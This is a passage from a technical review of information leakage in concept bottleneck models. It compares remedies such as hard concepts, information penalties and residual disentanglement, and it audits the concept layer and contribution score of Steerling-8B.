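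Missing concepts also explain less of the accuracy gap than the experiment suggests. On a bird task built the same way, Marcou and colleagues gave a linear classifier the true values of the 22 concepts, and it identified 84.9% of the birds. With all 112 concepts it identified every bird, so the omitted concepts account for only 15 points. Most of the leak-free model's errors must come from mispredicted concepts, which reduce accuracy more when the model has only 22 concepts to use. The free units probably help partly by providing a second estimate of the listed concepts.

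### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int measures accuracy only when every concept is correct, and people rarely make that many corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) studies what happens when only some concepts are corrected. It also proves that a correct edit can do unlimited harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

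The proof uses coins, but the same construction works for a restaurant rating. Suppose the right rating is 1 point for good food plus 3 points for a fair price, and price is not a listed concept. The free unit is 1 when the price and the model's food score differ and 0 when they match, so the predictor has to combine it with the food score to recover the price.

Suppose a meal has good food at a fair price, so its rating should be 4, but the encoder wrongly scores the food as 0. The free unit is 1 because the food score (0) differs from the price (1). From these two values, the predictor correctly decodes the price as 1 and outputs a rating of 3. If someone then corrects the food score to 1, the free unit stays at 1, so the predictor decodes the price as 0 and the rating drops to 1.

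In this construction, sufficiency falls short by the entropy of the encoder's mistakes, which is only 0.08 bits if the encoder is wrong 1% of the time. The harm grows without limit as the price is made worth more points. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions alone cannot guarantee useful edits, because an edit's usefulness also depends on the predictor. Training with L_int would discourage this particular code, since a free unit that recorded the price would give the right rating after every correction.

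In experiments, L_int did not prevent partial corrections from increasing the loss. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all the concepts reduced the average loss slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before any edits. An extra penalty on single edits that increase the loss cut this to 51.4% and left task accuracy almost unchanged, at about 78%.

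The rises in loss were small. The worst point averaged 0.0054 above the unedited loss with L_int and 0.0004 with the extra penalty. For comparison, correcting every concept in a model trained with neither term raised the loss by 0.0198. Harm was more common when the listed concepts left out more of what determined the species.

In practice, people also correct only some of the concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 705 people to classify either emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or photographs as one of two species of sparrow. Each model had six concepts. People who could edit the bird model's concepts made about one edit per photograph on average, and in each study about a third of those allowed to edit never did. An auditor should therefore look at the beginning of an intervention curve and at different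 orders of editing, not just at the accuracy after all the corrections.

### What the concept scores leave out

Even if every edit worked perfectly, the concept values could still hide reasons for the model's output, which is the most important objection for someone reading them. Parisini and colleagues call a concept bottleneck interpretable if its output can be traced uniquely to the values of meaningful concepts. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts do not state. If the model encodes this in its concept values, a clinician reading "tumour grade" cannot see one of the main reasons for the recommendation.

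Free units cause the same problem. Imagine a lending model with the displayed concepts "stable income" and "savings", plus a free unit that records the applicant's neighbourhood:

score = 2 × income + 2 × savings + 1.5 × neighbourhood − 3.

The model approves a loan when the score is above zero. Two applicants have a stable income and no savings. The one who lives in the favoured neighbourhood scores 0.5, and the other scores −1. Their displayed concepts are identical, but only the first applicant gets the loan. If the second applicant did have savings and the model had labelled them as having none, correcting that concept would raise the score to 1 and the loan would be approved. Every concept is accurate and every correction has the right effect, but the concepts don't show that neighbourhood matters.

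L_int can even reward this, because if neighbourhood helped to predict the loan decisions in the training data, sufficiency requires the free part to encode it. Sufficiency does not distinguish a legitimate missing concept from a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for the wrong reasons.

Experiments with bird photographs provide some evidence that this happens. Koh and colleagues built a data set in which each species had its own kind of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used this data set to compare MixCEM with IntCEM, a concept embedding model whose training also rewards good responses to edits. When the concept list was incomplete and every listed concept was corrected, IntCEM was more than ten points less accurate than MixCEM on the shuffled backgrounds, probably because its vectors still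 carried information about the background.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a general problem of neural networks. That is true, but people often add a concept layer to find out whether a model uses shortcuts, and a free unit lets the model encode a shortcut that no label describes.

He responds to the complaint about hidden reasons by arguing that no model with an incomplete concept set can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. A leaky model still gives a partial explanation and is more accurate, so he sees little reason to prefer the leak-free one.

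The diner example shows where this reply goes wrong. A leak-free model with one hard concept, good food, might predict that diners will like every meal with good food, and it would be right 75% of the time. A model with an added free unit for price would always be right. The leak-free model's one concept can't explain why a diner disliked a good meal that cost too much, but it fully explains why the model wrongly predicted that the diner would like it.

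The reply therefore treats the right answer and the model's output as the same thing. An incomplete leak-free model cannot account for the right answer, but its output depends only on the values it displays. In the earlier notation, with an encoder that always judges the food correctly, I(X;Ŷ|C) is zero for the leak-free model and 0.5 bits for the model with the free unit. The leak-free model has this advantage only if its concepts are hard or the reader sees the exact soft values.

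Leak-free models are less accurate, and the difference can be large, as the drop from 73.3% to 47.6% on the bird dataset shows. Someone who wants good predictions and is willing to correct mistakes may reasonably choose the leaky model, but they cannot rely on its concept scores to establish that neighbourhood played no part in a loan decision.

### Control and disclosure

Control and full disclosure are different properties. A model offers control if changing a concept changes the output as a person would expect from the concept's meaning. It offers full disclosure if the displayed concepts account for everything about the input that affects the output. The lending model offers control without full disclosure. A model can also offer full disclosure without control. With hard concepts and no bypass, it discloses everything its predictor receives, but an edit can still create a combination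 of concepts absent from the training data, and the resulting output may be useless.

Intervention curves test whether editing the concepts controls the model's output. A fall in accuracy after an edit may be a sign of hidden information, but a rise doesn't rule it out. To test whether the displayed concepts disclose all the information the model uses, an auditor has to keep them fixed and change or remove everything else.

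*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) tests models with a side channel by removing it. Its Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the model's answer stays the same. With 1,000 independent test examples, the measured score has at most a 1.3% chance of being off by 0.05 or more. A low score proves that the side channel often decides the answer. A high score is less conclusive, because the score does not capture changes in confidence that leave the answer the same, and removing the side channel does not remove surplus information from the concept units.

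The experiment by Bogani and colleagues suggests that seeing a model's concepts helps people even when they cannot edit them. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time. Those who also saw the concepts, but could not edit them, were right 68% of the time. Overall accuracy was 83% whether or not people could edit the concepts.

Editing may have helped more with the birds. People were right on 88% of the photographs where they edited a concept and 79% of the others. But they chose when to edit, so the photographs or the people may have differed in other ways.

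The predictors in both studies learned from true labels and received only yes-or-no concepts, with no free units. Any wrong prediction therefore came from either a mistaken concept on the screen or a poor rule for combining the concepts. The studies do not show whether people would do as well with a leaky model, where the mistake could come from a free unit and someone checking the concepts might find nothing to correct.

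## Ways to reduce leakage and what they cost

Leakage has several causes, and a remedy for one usually leaves the others in place.

### Hard concepts

Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 normally discards the encoder's uncertainty, but Havasi and colleagues keep it by sampling. Their hard model draws each concept as a 1 with the probability the encoder gives it. It draws 200 complete sets of concepts this way, runs the predictor on each and averages the results. If good food has a probability of 0.6, about 120 of the 200 sets will include it.

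The average still depends on the exact probabilities, so a reader who sees only rounded concepts doesn't see everything that affects the output. But the predictor learns from true labels and receives only 0s and 1s, so it cannot learn a code. In the earlier coin example, where the concept and the answer are independent, the predictor would give the answer a probability of 0.5 for either value of the concept, so the average would be 0.5 whether the unit's score was 0.9 or 0.8.

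Lockhart and colleagues run the encoder repeatedly with random neurons switched off, round each result, and use the share of "yes" votes as the concept's value. On their four clusters of points, where the concept is useless for predicting the answer, accuracy was 49.7%, so the leak had gone. On the data where uncertainty reveals the answer, accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary rounding. When they averaged the unrounded scores instead, the leak returned, and accuracy on the clusters was 83.7%. However, the vote share is still a soft value that varies with distance from the boundary between "yes" and "no" for points near it, and joint training could reward an encoder for using that variation.

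### Predicting concepts one after another

If a photograph shows either fur or scales, with equal probability, and the encoder scores them separately, a quarter of the draws will include both and another quarter will include neither. The autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues predicts each concept from the input and the concepts already drawn, so once it has drawn fur, it can give scales a probability near zero.

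Edits need an extra step, because a person may correct a concept that comes late in the order. If someone sets scales to 1, the model weights each set of earlier draws by the probability it gave to scales after those draws. Sets that include fur get almost no weight, so the edit also corrects fur.

The table gives results on the bird photographs. The middle column is much stricter than average concept accuracy because it requires all 112 concepts to be right at once.

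| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Havasi and colleagues attribute the soft models' low concept accuracy to leakage. That is plausible for λ = 0.01, where the model almost never gets every concept right but still identifies most birds. Leakage can't explain the gap between the independent soft model (48.1%) and the plain hard model (68.0%), because both train their encoders only on concept labels. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. The hard models also had a more flexible predictor.

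The two figures for the autoregressive model are nearly equal, probably because every bird of a species has the same labels. A few early concepts can identify the species, and the model can then predict the rest without using the photograph.

On hospital records, where the task is to compute a warning score from vital signs, the autoregressive model was right 48.5% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the plain hard model and 48.0% for the best soft ones. It took about twice as long to train as the plain hard model on the bird data and six times as long on the hospital records. A text generator would need extra time at every token, because it would have to draw its concepts in sequence first.

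Modelling the links between concepts could itself cause leakage. Park tested a model that also learns such links, and its accuracy fell to chance after training on shuffled concept labels, as expected if the model doesn't leak.

### A penalty on surplus information

Rounding happens after the encoder computes its scores, so it doesn't limit what information the scores can contain. Almudévar and colleagues instead penalise I(Z;X|C), the information a unit's value Z carries about the input X beyond what the concept C accounts for. Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large network, so they derive a substitute in three steps.

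1. Compare two distributions of the unit's value. One, p(z|x), is for a single review. The other, p(z|c), covers all reviews with the same label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Its average here equals I(Z;X|C). If the distributions always match, the value reveals nothing about the review except its label.
2. The distribution p(z|c) is unknown, so replace it with a chosen one, q(z|c). Then

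   average KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c)) = I(Z;X|C) + average KL(p(z|c) ‖ q(z|c)).

The last term cannot be negative, so the left side is never smaller than the leakage, and reducing it lowers the upper limit on the leakage. The distributions are chosen to make the left side easy to compute. The encoder produces a number f(x) and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen q(z|c) is a bell curve of the same width, centred on 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence between two bell curves of this width is half the squared distance between their centres, so the penalty is ½(f(x) − 3)² when the concept is present and ½(f(x) + 3)² when it is absent.

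The full training loss is

task loss + β × concept loss + γ × penalty,

with the last two terms summed over all units.

Suppose a unit encodes the answer as in the coin example, with f(x) equal to 3.2 or 2.8 when the concept is present and −2.8 or −3.2 when it is absent. Each value is 0.2 from its target, so the penalty is 0.02, or 0.03 bits after converting from natural logarithms. The unit can therefore carry at most 0.03 bits beyond its label. Without the noise, the same four values would reveal the whole 1-bit answer. The limit holds only if the model still adds the noise when people use it.

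Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty by leaving some useful properties off the concept list. They measured leakage as the share of the uncertainty about those properties that the units removed when the true labels were already known.

| Data | Leakage without penalty | Leakage with strongest penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
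| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird photographs | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animal photographs | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The collapse in accuracy on the simple objects is the correct result, because the listed concepts contain little information about the shape the model has to predict. The original accuracy of nearly 100% came from information that the concept labels didn't cover.

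On CIFAR-10 the penalty removed almost no leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult on varied data. Some of the remaining leakage may come from errors, since the units mispredicted about 15% of the concept labels and those errors can also carry information.

With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100.0%. The measure tested for the colours of the floor and wall, which together with the concepts determine the shape. The units could have encoded the shape itself instead. When accuracy remains far above what the concepts alone allow, a low score for a few suspected properties is therefore weak evidence that little information leaks.

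These experiments also show that, to find out what drives the output, an auditor has to measure the values that the predictor receives. On MPI3D, the scores inside the autoregressive hard model leaked 28.2%, as much as an ordinary bottleneck, but the model's accuracy was only 24.2%. The leak was in the scores before rounding and never reached the predictor.

### Training the predictor on true labels

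Independent training removes the reward for leakage, because the encoder and the predictor never adapt to each other. Guide Labs uses a related method, teacher forcing, in Steerling-8B.

How much accuracy is lost by reducing leakage depends on the concept list. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five, with only the groups as concepts. Each group contains five classes, so predictions based on the group alone can be at most 20% accurate. The independently trained bottleneck reached 11%, and a model with a residual reached 60%.

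Marcou and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy with hard concepts on animal photographs. With all 85 concepts, a hard model scored 92.3% and an ordinary network 92.9%. With nine concepts, the hard model fell to 68.2%. A linear classifier given the true values of those nine scored 76.2%, so most of the drop came from the missing concepts. On the birds, by contrast, most of the errors came from mispredicted concepts.

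For text, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 86.2% for independent training on the AG News stories, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary classifier. On the DBpedia encyclopedia entries, the figures were 98.1% and 99.3%.

Independent training with soft scores doesn't remove all surplus information. In the restaurant example, good food has a weight of 2. If two reviews score 0.10 and 0.14 on it, their totals differ by 0.08, which can decide a borderline verdict even if the difference comes from something unrelated to food. The predictor still responds to such differences, even though it hasn't learned to exploit them. An auditor can check how often they matter by rounding the scores and counting how many outputs change, and permanently rounding the scores removes them.

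### Using a leakage score as a training loss

The multimodal paper's model, f-CBM, keeps joint training but adds a penalty based on the concepts-task leakage score (CTL). The penalty squares the score's difference between unit and label instead of setting negative values to zero. Too simple a predictor encourages leakage, so f-CBM also uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network instead of a linear predictor. This network passes each concept value through its own learned curve and adds up the results.

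On AG News, with the smaller of two base models, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Error in concept values | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 86.6% | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| Label-free | 91.0% | 1.264 | 0.212 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.101 | 0.244 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.056 | 0.005 |

On DBpedia, f-CBM cut the CTL from CT-CBM's 0.448 to 0.003 and scored 99.2%, compared with CT-CBM's 99.3%. These are the best results for text among the remedies here, but training directly on a score makes that score less reliable as a test. The CTL is computed one unit at a time, so the penalty doesn't prevent codes spread over several units, like the earlier one based on word counts. f-CBM's 4-point lead over independent training could come from its better predictor or from such a code. Makonnen and colleagues' conditional measure, which is computed over all the units together, could help distinguish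 these explanations.

Like the CTL, the penalty would not detect a "good food" unit that encoded fair price instead. Only the concept loss would discourage this. Because the difference is squared, a unit that detects its concept poorly can also lower the penalty by adding information about the answer from any source.

The flexible predictor can also make leakage easier, because a curve can decode the coin unit but a single cut-off cannot. It adds nothing for hard concepts, since a straight line can pass through any two points. The concepts here had graded values, however, and the flexible predictor reduced task leakage by 30% on average on news stories with pictures. The leakage penalty reduced task leakage by 73% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. On the same data, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy rose consistently as the researchers corrected its concepts.

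### Separating the residual from the concepts

Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways of preventing a residual from also encoding the concepts. They gave the predictor true concept labels during training, so it could not learn to use information leaked through the concept units.

- Decorrelation adds a penalty on the covariance between concept units and residual units.
- Iterative normalisation rescales and rotates the units in each batch of examples to remove their correlations.
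- Mutual information minimisation trains a second network to predict the residual from the concepts. The penalty is how much better this network does with an image's own concepts than with those of other images.

The first two methods remove only correlation, and uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other, as U and U² did in the earlier example. Suppose the residual records a review's sentiment as −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely, and the concept "strongly worded" is its square. The residual and its product with the concept both average zero, so the covariance is zero, but the mutual information is 0.92 bits, the concept's entire entropy. If someone edits "strongly worded", the predictor can still recover the old value from the residual.

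As printed, the decorrelation penalty also skips each pair of a concept and the residual unit with the same number, such as concept 1 and residual unit 1. Even a linear copy of a concept could therefore go unpenalized in that unit.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested each model with the true concepts, with concepts from another image chosen at random, and with a random residual. The table gives the accuracy on birds with all 112 concepts.

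| Model | No change | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Untreated residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Decorrelation | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Iterative normalisation | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The untreated model's concepts had little effect on its answers until someone corrected them. It still identified three quarters of the birds when given the wrong concepts, but almost none when given the wrong residual. Its intervention curve would look healthy anyway, because the model gained 14 points from true concepts.

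Minimising mutual information worked much better than removing correlation, but it didn't remove all the copied information from the residual. With the complete concept set, which makes the residual unnecessary, the model still got 19% right when given the wrong concepts, compared with 2% for the model without a residual. Minimising mutual information also lowered accuracy by 3 points on the birds and 5 on knee x-rays. On CIFAR-100, where the residual is needed, it didn't lower accuracy, and it reduced accuracy with the wrong concepts from 59% to 8%.

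In a later version, *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) report that on five data sets the mutual information method restores the model's reliance on concepts without reducing predictive performance. They call the problem concept-residual overlap.

Even perfect independence doesn't make a residual safe. Verghese and colleagues constructed an example to show that correct edits can do harm. Its free unit records whether the price and the food score differ. If the chance of a fair price is 50% whatever the food score, this unit is independent of the food score and a mutual information penalty would ignore it. The residual also remains unlabelled, so in a lending model it can still hold the applicant's neighbourhood even when it is independent.

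Marcou and colleagues take the opposite approach and use the dependence instead of removing it. Their model learns how uncertainty about each concept goes together with uncertainty about each free unit. After an edit to one concept, a free unit moves by

(covariance ÷ variance of the concept) × change in the concept.

With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, moving a concept's logit from −2 to 2 raises the free unit's logit by 2. When nine concepts were used on the animals, the model with 20 free units scored 91.8%, compared with 68.2% for the hard model. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the update can miss a free unit's copy of a concept. If the unit closely tracks the concept across photographs but the model learns almost no covariance between them within any single photograph, the edit leaves the copy in place.

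Havasi and colleagues make their side channel optional. It consists of yes-or-no units, and a small extra network is trained to predict their values from the concepts alone. Averaging over these predicted values gives an answer that doesn't use the side channel. The same model can give both an accurate answer that uses the side channel and an answer based only on the concepts, and an auditor can compare them. In their tests, the answer without the side channel was about as accurate as that of a model built without one.

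The two predictions also provide an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X).

In the diner example, the verdict has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the concept "good food" provides 0.31 of them, so completeness is 0.38. Adding the concept "fair price" raises completeness to 1. Completeness helps a designer decide whether to add concepts, but it does not measure what else a unit carries.

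### Adding concepts

A longer concept list reduces the need for leakage because it leaves out less of the information the model needs. But with soft units, more information can also leak through a longer list. Suppose the hidden state is two numbers, a and b, and the layer has one unit, "good food", equal to a + b. The predictor cannot recover a and b from the sum. Adding a second unit, "good service", equal to a − b lets it recover both, since a is half the sum of the units and b is half their difference. The layer then passes on the entire hidden state, even though both units have reasonable names. In general, this happens once the layer has as many independent linear units as there are numbers in the hidden state.

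*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows that the concept names need not matter in many recent image models. These models compute the concepts with one table of weights and the classes with another, and multiplying the tables gives a single linear classifier. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

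To fix this, they put a non-linear layer in the encoder, so that the two tables no longer merge into one. Irrelevant concepts then lower accuracy by about 25 points, which shows that the concepts now matter but not that the leak has gone. The model scored 85.5% with relevant concepts, so it was still right about 60% of the time with irrelevant ones, when chance is 1%. The training targets explain much of this. An image-and-text model scores each image against each string, and even a meaningless string gets a score that varies with the image. The random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues were informative for the same reason.

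Tapli and colleagues also trained the predictor to imitate a classifier that doesn't use concepts. This raised the predictor's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the classifier it imitated. They warn that models trained this way may encode class information outside the declared concepts. The concern is reasonable because the method rewards agreement with a classifier that doesn't use those concepts.

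A designer can screen a concept list before training. Tapli and colleagues convert each image's 100 highest concept scores into shares and compute their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law concepts and 4.57 for random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61. The difference was much smaller on bird images, with 4.31 for human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law concepts. A designer can use this test to reject an absurd list, but not to detect leakage in a model trained on a good one.

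### Remedies compared

The accuracy costs below come from the experiments above and would differ for other concept lists and tasks.

| Remedy | Cause addressed | Cost | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | Room for extra information in soft scores | Lost uncertainty; 24 points on animals with nine concepts | Retrain on shuffled labels: accuracy should fall to chance |
| Autoregressive hard concepts | Encoder scores each concept separately | Two to six times the training time of plain hard concepts | Same, plus edits that should change related concepts |
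| Information penalty | Training does nothing to remove surplus information | 2 to 4 points on photographs; up to 75 when concepts say little about the task | Conditional leakage, measured on the values the predictor receives |
| Independent training | Reward for a hidden code | 1 to 5 points on text; far more when key concepts are missing | Replace scores with their own rounded values |
| Leakage score as a loss (f-CBM) | Reward for a hidden code; predictor too simple | Under 1 point on text | A leakage measure not used in training |
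| Mutual information penalty on the residual | Residual copies the concepts | 0 to 5 points | Swap in another input's concepts, then a random residual |
| Residual updated after edits | Edits leave the residual's copy unchanged | A covariance table that grows with the square of the number of units | Intervention curves with small and large residuals |
| Optional side channel | Output depends on unlabelled units | The accuracy that the side channel added | Compare predictions with and without it |
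| More concepts | Missing concepts | More labelling; more room for leakage in soft units | Retrain with irrelevant concepts: accuracy should collapse |

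## A worked case: the concept layer of Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, combines several of these remedies: a very long concept list, teacher forcing for part of its training, and a penalty on overlap between labelled and unlabelled units. Guide Labs published the model's weights with its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), so outsiders can run the checks described below.

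The model fills in blanks instead of writing strictly from left to right. According to Madsen and colleagues, it starts with 64 blank positions, predicts a token for each, fills in the prediction with the highest confidence, and repeats until no blanks are left, then moves on to the next 64. The concept layer computes new values for every blank at every step, so an auditor who wants to know why a token appeared needs the values from the step that filled it in.

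### Two kinds of concepts and a residual

The layer has 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones. The labels come from Atlas, Guide Labs' automatic annotation system. A language model tagged 44 million short passages (chunks), and Guide Labs grouped the tags into concepts. A second model then labelled the rest of the training text. Each label applies to a whole chunk of roughly 150 to 250 tokens, so it doesn't show where in the chunk the concept appears. The labels are also loose. When Madsen and colleagues checked them, they counted an annotation as successful if the concept was at least minimally present.

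At each position, the layer adds up the concepts' learned vectors, weighted by each concept's probability, into a labelled part k and an unlabelled part u. It then subtracts both from the hidden state h to get a third part, the residual:

ε = h − k − u.

The output head receives k + u + ε. Because the head is linear, the logit of any token y splits into three terms:

logit(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y,

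where W_y is the head's list of weights for that token. Since mid-training, a shorter second stage of training, only the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones contribute at each position. A reader can therefore write any logit as at most 160 concept terms plus a residual term.

### The sum equals the original hidden state

Putting the definition of ε into the sum gives

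k + u + (h − k − u) = h.

The output head receives the same input it would receive without the concept layer. Suppose h is (2, 5), k is (1, 3) and u is (0.5, 1). The residual is then (0.5, 1), and k, u and the residual add up to h. If the labelled units were badly broken and k came out as (100, −7), the residual would be (−98.5, 11) and the sum would still be (2, 5).

So the residual completely bypasses the concept layer. Everything in the hidden state reaches the output whatever the concept units hold, so the layer doesn't restrict information unless someone removes the residual. Madsen and colleagues correctly describe the split of each logit as exact, but it would be just as exact with random concept units, because the residual makes up any difference.

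The same cancellation affects editing. If someone changes k and the model then recomputes the residual, the residual changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. An edit works only if the model keeps the old residual or leaves it out. The released model leaves it out whenever someone sets a labelled unit directly, so comparing the edited output with the ordinary output mixes the effect of the new value with the effect of removing the residual. A better baseline is an edit that sets the unit to the value it already has.

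Ismail and colleagues' December 2025 design has no residual, so the head receives only k + u. Their post mentions "residual representations" in discussing measurements, but this probably means the unlabelled part, which they train to match whatever the labels leave over. The February 2026 announcement describes the residual as a separate pathway, so the released model has a bypass that the 2025 design lacks. Guide Labs calls this residual a "small correction term for reconstruction fidelity" on its software page.

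Without the residual, the layer is a real bottleneck, but a wide one. The choice of which 32 of the 33,732 labelled units to use can convey up to 364 bits at each position, not counting the units' exact values. Picking the next token takes only about 17 bits.

### What the contribution score measures

Madsen and colleagues track four interpretability metrics. The table gives their values after each stage of training.

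| Metric | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Label alignment (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Concept contribution is the figure that bears on the bypass. For a token y it is

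(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|),

averaged over many predictions. In the announcement, Guide Labs reports a value of over 84% and takes it as a sign that editing concepts changes what the model really does, instead of nudging a side channel.

The score cannot support that conclusion, because it measures the size of each term and not its effect on the choice of token. A model chooses between tokens by the differences between their logits, and adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. Suppose the next word is either "good" or "bad":

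| | "good" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled part | 5 | 5 |
| Unlabelled part | 3 | 3 |
| Residual | 1 | −1 |
| Logit | 9 | 7 |

The contribution score is 8/9, or 0.89, for both words, about the same as Steerling-8B's. The model picks "good" 88% of the time, but without the residual it would pick each word half the time.

The score also counts unlabelled concepts as concepts. A model whose labelled part was always zero could score 1.0, and Madsen and colleagues point out that any model without a residual scores 1.0 by construction. Their main results don't include a separate score for the labelled units, which someone reading the labels would most want. Anyone with the weights can compute it by using |k·W_y| alone as the numerator. An even more useful test would be to remove the labelled part, the unlabelled part and the residual one at a time and measure how many bits worse the predictions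 become.

### With and without the residual

Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1 billion parameters without a residual. Its capability fell far enough behind that they kept the residual in the final design. Yet according to the announcement, removing the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

These results can both be right, because one concerns training without a residual and the other concerns removing it from a model that has already been trained. During training, the residual gives the language-modelling loss a direct route to the hidden state, which may make learning easier even if the finished model hardly needs it. Bhan and colleagues used a residual in much the same way, to help with training, and removed it once the classifier was ready. Madsen and colleagues also drop the residual at random during training,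 so that the model is trained to work without it. Size may matter too, since the concept contribution rose with training compute. Benchmarks of this kind also often measure only which of a few answers the model rates most likely, and many probabilities can shift without changing that answer.

The small effect suggests that an auditor could close this bypass by leaving the residual out permanently, with only a modest loss in performance. But the test removes only the residual, so it doesn't show how much the model then relies on labelled versus unlabelled units. Replacing the unlabelled part with one from another text, as Zabounidis and colleagues did with their residuals, would help to settle that.

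Training without a residual could also make the labels less trustworthy. To save memory, Guide Labs stores the vectors of the unlabelled concepts in a compressed form that confines u to 256 directions, while the hidden state has several thousand. Without a residual, the labelled part would have to carry anything outside those 256 directions, even if it didn't match the labels.

### Labels for chunks, values for tokens

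The concept loss compares a chunk's labels with the probability that the concept appears at least once in the chunk:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the unit's values at the blanked-out tokens of the chunk. Suppose a chunk has the label "legal text" and the unit gives 0.99 at one token. P is then at least 0.99 whatever the unit does at the other tokens, so its values there can vary almost freely. Some of that variation may be meaningful, because some words are more legal than others. But the loss would tolerate almost any other pattern equally well, including one that recorded who had paid for the text.

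The concept loss is also very weak for any single unit. Madsen and colleagues print it as an average over all 33,732 concepts and give it the same weight as the language-modelling loss. In the earlier coin example, hiding the answer in a unit's exact value raised that unit's concept loss by 0.085 bits, which adds only about 0.0000025 bits to the average. A hidden code would therefore lower the total loss if it improved the average prediction by even a few millionths of a bit. Ismail and colleagues described the loss as a sum over concepts, which would penalize such a code far more, but the reported value of 0.002 fits an average much better.

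### When the language-modelling loss reaches the labelled units

Madsen and colleagues recognise that the language-modelling loss can push labelled units to encode more than their labels. To limit this, they use teacher forcing, which replaces k with the sum of the vectors for the annotated concepts in a share of training cases. That share starts at 100%, falls to 50% during pretraining and reaches zero by the end of mid-training. Instruction tuning uses no teacher forcing.

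In small-scale tests, letting the share fall below 50% during pretraining made the concept vectors fit their labels less well and didn't improve capability. Mid-training reduced the share to zero because no labels are available when people use the model, and label alignment still rose slightly. Most of the vectors had probably settled by then, since mid-training covered only 150 billion of the 1.35 trillion training tokens. Neither result is much evidence about leakage, because label alignment depends on which words a concept's vector promotes, not on what activates the unit.

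The residual also affects how far the loss can reach. Let m be 1 when the model keeps the residual and 0 when it drops it. The output head receives

k + u + m(h − k − u) = mh + (1 − m)(k + u).

When m is 1, k disappears from the right-hand side. Changing a labelled unit then has no effect on the output, so the language-modelling loss has no gradient with respect to that unit. When m is 0, the output depends on k and the loss can change the labelled units.

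The loss therefore reaches those units when the model both uses its own concept predictions and drops the residual. The model dropped the residual at a rate of 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 in mid-training. Both conditions hold about 5% of the time late in pretraining (0.5 × 0.1) and about 30% of the time by the end of mid-training (1 × 0.3).

These are rough figures, because the description of the training leaves some details open:

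- Training may block the loss from passing through the copy of k inside the residual. The cancellation would then fail during learning, and the loss would reach the labelled units whenever the model used its own predictions. That would be half the time late in pretraining and all the time by the end of mid-training.
- During teacher forcing, the residual may still contain the model's own k instead of the version built from the labels. If so, the loss could reach the labelled units even then.
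- Training may drop the whole residual at once or only some of its numbers. Standard methods also scale up the numbers they keep, which would make the cancellation imperfect.

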